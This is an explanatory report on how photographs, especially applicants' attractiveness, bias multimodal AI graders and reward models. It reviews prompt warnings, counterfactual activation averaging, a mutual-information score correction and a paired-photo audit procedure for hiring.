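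*Real Images, Worse Judgments* (Jiang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested a more specific warning on a simpler task. Five multimodal models rated about 2,100 English words for how concrete they are, from 1 to 5, or how easily they bring an image to mind, from 1 to 7. The models saw the words with no picture, a blank white picture, random noise, a photograph retrieved for the word, or a photograph retrieved for a different word. Both ratings are about the word, so any picture shown with it is incidental. The researchers compared the models' ratings with published human ones.

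Photographs retrieved for the word tended to raise the models' ratings, which often made ratings of concrete words more accurate and ratings of abstract words less accurate. To see whether people react in the same way, Jiang and colleagues had 50 participants rate 500 of the words with either a blank picture or a photograph. For words that are hard to picture, the photographs increased people's typical error from 1.24 to 1.43 points and that of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL from 1.62 to 2.32. Photographs that the researchers judged unrelated to the word raised people's ratings by only 0.05 points, but raised the models' ratings by 0.30 to 1.65.

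The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt warning that the image might be irrelevant and asking for a rating based only on the word. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL. The first two numeric columns are root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large mistakes, and the last is the change in the average size of the error.

| Words | Error with no picture | Error with a photograph | Change after the warning |
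|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 0.77 | 1.07 | -0.10 |
| Concrete | 1.14 | 0.82 | +0.24 |
| Hard to picture | 1.64 | 2.34 | -0.37 |
| Easy to picture | 1.11 | 1.01 | -0.03 |

The warning helped most with words that are hard to picture, where the photographs had done the most harm. But it worsened ratings of concrete words, which the photographs had improved. The model apparently relied less on photographs in general, not just on misleading ones. The effect also depended heavily on the warning's wording. Of five versions, the best reduced the average error on hard-to-picture words by 0.39 points and the worst increased it by 0.17.

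Results also differed between a blank picture and no picture. On hard-to-picture words, another model, Pixtral, had an error of 2.68 with no picture and 1.25 with a white one. An employer that covers applicants' photographs with a blank rectangle should therefore add the same rectangle to applications without photographs.

Neither experiment tested whether a warning reduces the influence of an attractive face. Xiao and colleagues ran a closer test, using pictures of workers that differed only in gender. The model chose between two occupations, and the bias score measured how much its choice depended on the worker's gender. Asking LLaVA-1.5 to remove any bias from its first answer didn't lower the score, which went from 23.2% to 24.4%. Asking it to explain possible biases in the options before answering lowered the score to 13.6%, but accuracy fell from 68.5% to 62.1%.

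A prompt can reduce bias by making a model less accurate. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 gave the correct answer, "legal secretary", a probability of 94% for one picture and 77% for the version with the other gender. After the model explained possible biases, those probabilities fell to 16% and 6%. The gap was smaller, but the model now rejected the correct answer for both pictures.

Training can have a similar effect on people. In a 1980 experiment by Bernardin and Pence, students who were taught to avoid halo and leniency errors showed less of both, but their ratings were also less accurate.

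### Averaging over counterfactual versions

Xiao and colleagues had more success with a method that changes the model's internal activity. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish men from women using the model's vectors for 1,000 photographs of each. This gave them a direction that corresponds to gender. For each new picture, the method computes a second version of the vectors, shifted along this direction towards the other gender. It then combines the next-word predictions from the two versions at the layer where they differ most.

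On LLaVA-1.5, this reduced the bias score from 23.2% to 7.9% without lowering accuracy. Generating 128 tokens took 7.8 seconds instead of 5.5, which was still faster than asking the model to revise its answer (10.2 seconds). A very large shift started to increase the bias again. The method also requires full access to the model, so a company can't apply it to a commercial model it uses through a public interface.

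Xiao and colleagues tested gender and race, but not attractiveness. One could compute a direction for attractiveness from the original and filtered faces used by Gulati and colleagues, but it would also capture the filter's effects on apparent age and femininity.

A company without access to the model's internals could edit the photographs and average the model's scores across each applicant's versions. This works for gender because every applicant appears once as a man and once as a woman. It works less well for attractiveness because applicants still differ after a beauty filter. Suppose one applicant rates 3 for attractiveness before the filter and 5 after it, while another rates 5 and 6. Their averages are 4 and 5.5, so the gap only shrinks from 2 points to 1.5. To remove it, the company would have to edit every face to the same set of attractiveness levels, and each extra version needs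 another call to the model.

*The Role of Model Confidence on Bias Effects in Measured Uncertainties* (2025) describes rephrasing prompts and shuffling answer options to average out the effects of wording and order. This averaging does not remove the effect of a face that appears with every version of the prompt.

### Correcting the score

Mannering and colleagues tried to remove attractiveness bias from reward models after they had produced their scores. The correction uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another:

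I(A;S) = sum over all combinations of p(a,s) ln[p(a,s)/(p(a)p(s))]

Here p(a,s) is how often attractiveness a and score s occur together, and p(a)p(s) is how often they would do so if they were unrelated. Suppose half of a set of faces are attractive and half get high scores. If 40% of the faces are both attractive and high-scoring, 40% are neither, and the other two combinations make up 10% each, then

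I = 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.25) + 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.25) = 0.19

If each of the four combinations made up 25% of the total, the mutual information would be zero, so knowing how attractive a face is would not help predict its score.

Let S be the original score, A the attractiveness estimated by a separate model, and Ŝ the corrected score. The researchers choose the numbers β₀ and β₁ that minimise

||S - Ŝ||² + λI(A;Ŝ), where Ŝ = S + β₀A + β₁

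The first term penalises large changes to the scores, and the second penalises any remaining link with attractiveness. The weight λ sets the balance between them. Since S - Ŝ is -(β₀A + β₁), the first term is the average square of β₀A + β₁. Adding a constant to every score doesn't affect the mutual information, so β₁ only has to keep the first term small. The best choice is -β₀ times the average attractiveness Ā, which gives

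Ŝ = S + β₀(A - Ā)

The average score stays the same. If β₀ is negative, attractive faces lose points and plain ones gain them.

For example, suppose A and S are normally distributed, each with a variance of 1, and correlate at 0.33. The mutual information is then -½ ln(1 - r²), where r is the correlation between A and the corrected score. Mannering and colleagues set λ to 8 times the variance of S. With that weight, the total is smallest when β₀ is about -0.27, so a face one standard deviation more attractive than average loses 0.27 points. The correlation falls from 0.33 to about 0.06. Removing it completely would require a β₀ of -0.33 and larger changes to the scores.

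The results on generated faces were similar. For pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between HPSv3's scores and estimated attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. The researchers used 1,000 pictures to choose β₀ and β₁ and another 9,000 to test the correction. Across all 20 combinations of four reward models and five generators, the average correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.05.

Those figures depend on the model that estimates attractiveness, and Mannering and colleagues acknowledge that the correction inherits that model's biases. If it overrates young women's faces, for instance, the correction will take too many points from them. Random errors in the estimates also leave some of the effect in place. Suppose the estimates correlate at 0.8 with people's judgements of attractiveness. Even if the correction removed all correlation with the estimates, a reward score that originally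 correlated with those judgements at 0.33 would still correlate with them at about 0.12.

A single β₀ also can't correct a bias that differs between groups. If each extra point of attractiveness adds 0.4 to women's scores and nothing to men's, an average correction subtracts 0.2 per point from both. Attractive women then keep half of their advantage and attractive men are put at a disadvantage, although the overall correlation between attractiveness and score may be close to zero.

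Sometimes a score should depend on attractiveness. If a prompt asks for a beautiful face, the correction would penalise the pictures that follow the prompt best. Mannering and colleagues want scores to depend on attractiveness only when the prompt requests it, but none of their test prompts did. A developer would therefore need a way to recognise such requests and turn the correction off. Misshapen eyes make a face less attractive but are also a fault in the picture, so a correction that removes every link with attractiveness may remove part of the penalty for such faults.

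This method is a poor choice for hiring because an employer would have to run software that rates each applicant's looks. Removing the photograph is simpler and less intrusive.

Correcting scores also leaves the bias in the data that developers use to train the next reward model. Besides rewording the instructions to raters, developers could encourage them to take more time. Participants who spent longer on the survey by Mannering and colleagues tended to show less attractiveness bias, but the trend was not statistically significant.

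### Changing the procedure

Scoring each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the apparent spill-over between marks in Sunkavalli's essay experiment. With images, each call should also include only the evidence for its criterion. For example, a designer's portfolio should be included in the call that scores layout but not in the one that scores years of experience, which needs only the dates.

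*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) lists other remedies researchers have used with model judges, including fixed rules, reference answers, swapping item order and making answers equally long. Each targets a particular problem. Hwang and colleagues showed every pair of pictures in both orders, but GPT-4.1-mini still favoured the edited ones. In four of their five types of picture, a set that had won no more often than its rival before the edit won more often afterwards.

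Frame-of-reference training is a counterpart to fixed rules and reference answers for human raters. It teaches them what good and poor performance look like on each criterion, rather than warning them about halo effects, and generally improves their accuracy. A marking guide with an example of each score might also improve a multimodal model's accuracy, although the guide's effect on attractiveness bias is untested.

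Evidence from universities suggests that hiding students' faces reduces the effect of attractiveness on grades for women but not for men. Mehic (2022) compared the grades of Swedish engineering students before and after teaching moved online during the pandemic. In person, attractive students of both sexes earned higher grades in non-quantitative courses, where teachers have more contact with students. Online, attractive women's grades fell but attractive men kept their advantage, so part of the in-person advantage may have come from something other than teachers' reactions to faces.

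Human review can reintroduce the bias if the reviewer sees the photograph, and the students in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment didn't notice such an influence on their own ratings. Reviewers should score the application without the photograph and before they see the model's score. They only need to review applicants near the cut-off. If a company interviews the top tenth and worries about score shifts of up to 0.2 standard deviations, only the roughly 7% of applicants within that distance of the cut-off are likely to get a different result.

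### An audit for a company to run

A company that still shows photos to its grader can measure how much the photos affect who gets an interview. This would be an extra test, because the audits New York City requires don't cover looks.

A company using a multimodal grader should first check that the model uses images at all, since the models in the pilot by Alvero and colleagues didn't do so consistently. The company could supply a required certificate as an image and check that the score rises.

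The company should also set a threshold before it sees any results. One reasonable choice is a gap of at most 2 percentage points between the interview rates for more and less attractive versions of the same applicants. If 10% of the less attractive versions get an interview, up to 12% of the more attractive ones may. This is slightly stricter than the four-fifths rule, which would allow 12.5%.

To make the matched pairs, the company can attach volunteers' faces to past applications, with each face edited to look more attractive in one version and less attractive in the other. Editing both versions makes it less likely that the editing itself explains a difference. Clothes, expression and background should stay the same, and human raters should check that the two versions look different in attractiveness but similar in age. In a comparable check of their 480 edited photographs, Chen and colleagues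 found that 97.9% showed the intended race and gender.

An audit should use the company's own prompt, scoring format and cut-off. Chen and colleagues found that models tended to choose men when asked who earned more, but women when asked whom they would feel safer approaching. In a separate test with written biographies, gaps in recommended salaries varied between occupations and were largest for chief executives. The company should therefore audit each type of job separately.

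The number of pairs depends on how often the edit changes a decision in either direction. If this happens in a share d of pairs, and the company wants a 95% margin of error of w, it needs approximately

n = 1.96² × d / w²

With d at 5% and w at 1 percentage point, the company would need about 1,900 pairs. Without matching, it would need about 6,900 applications in each group for the same precision.

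Suppose the company tests 2,000 pairs. In 190 pairs both versions get an interview, in 90 only the more attractive version does, and in 10 only the less attractive one does. The interview rates are 14% and 10%, a difference of 4 points with a margin of error of about 1. Even the low end of that range, 3 points, is above the 2-point threshold, so the grader fails. It would pass if the whole range were within 2 points of zero. If the range crosses the threshold, the company needs more pairs.

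This calculation assumes that every pair uses a different face. If the company uses 100 faces 20 times each, and results for the same face correlate at 0.05, the 2,000 pairs provide as much information as about 1,030 independent ones. To handle a similar problem, Chen and colleagues calculated their margins of error by resampling whole source photographs instead of individual answers. They also discarded 19.2% of their head-to-head comparisons, mainly because the models refused to answer. A company should count refusals as a separate result, since an applicant whom the grader refuses to score may never reach an interviewer.

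After trying a remedy, the company can run the same pairs again, along with some clearly strong and clearly weak résumés to check that the grader still tells them apart. It should also have the grader score all the applications without photographs. If the grader separates strong and weak applicants equally well that way, the company has no reason to show it photographs.
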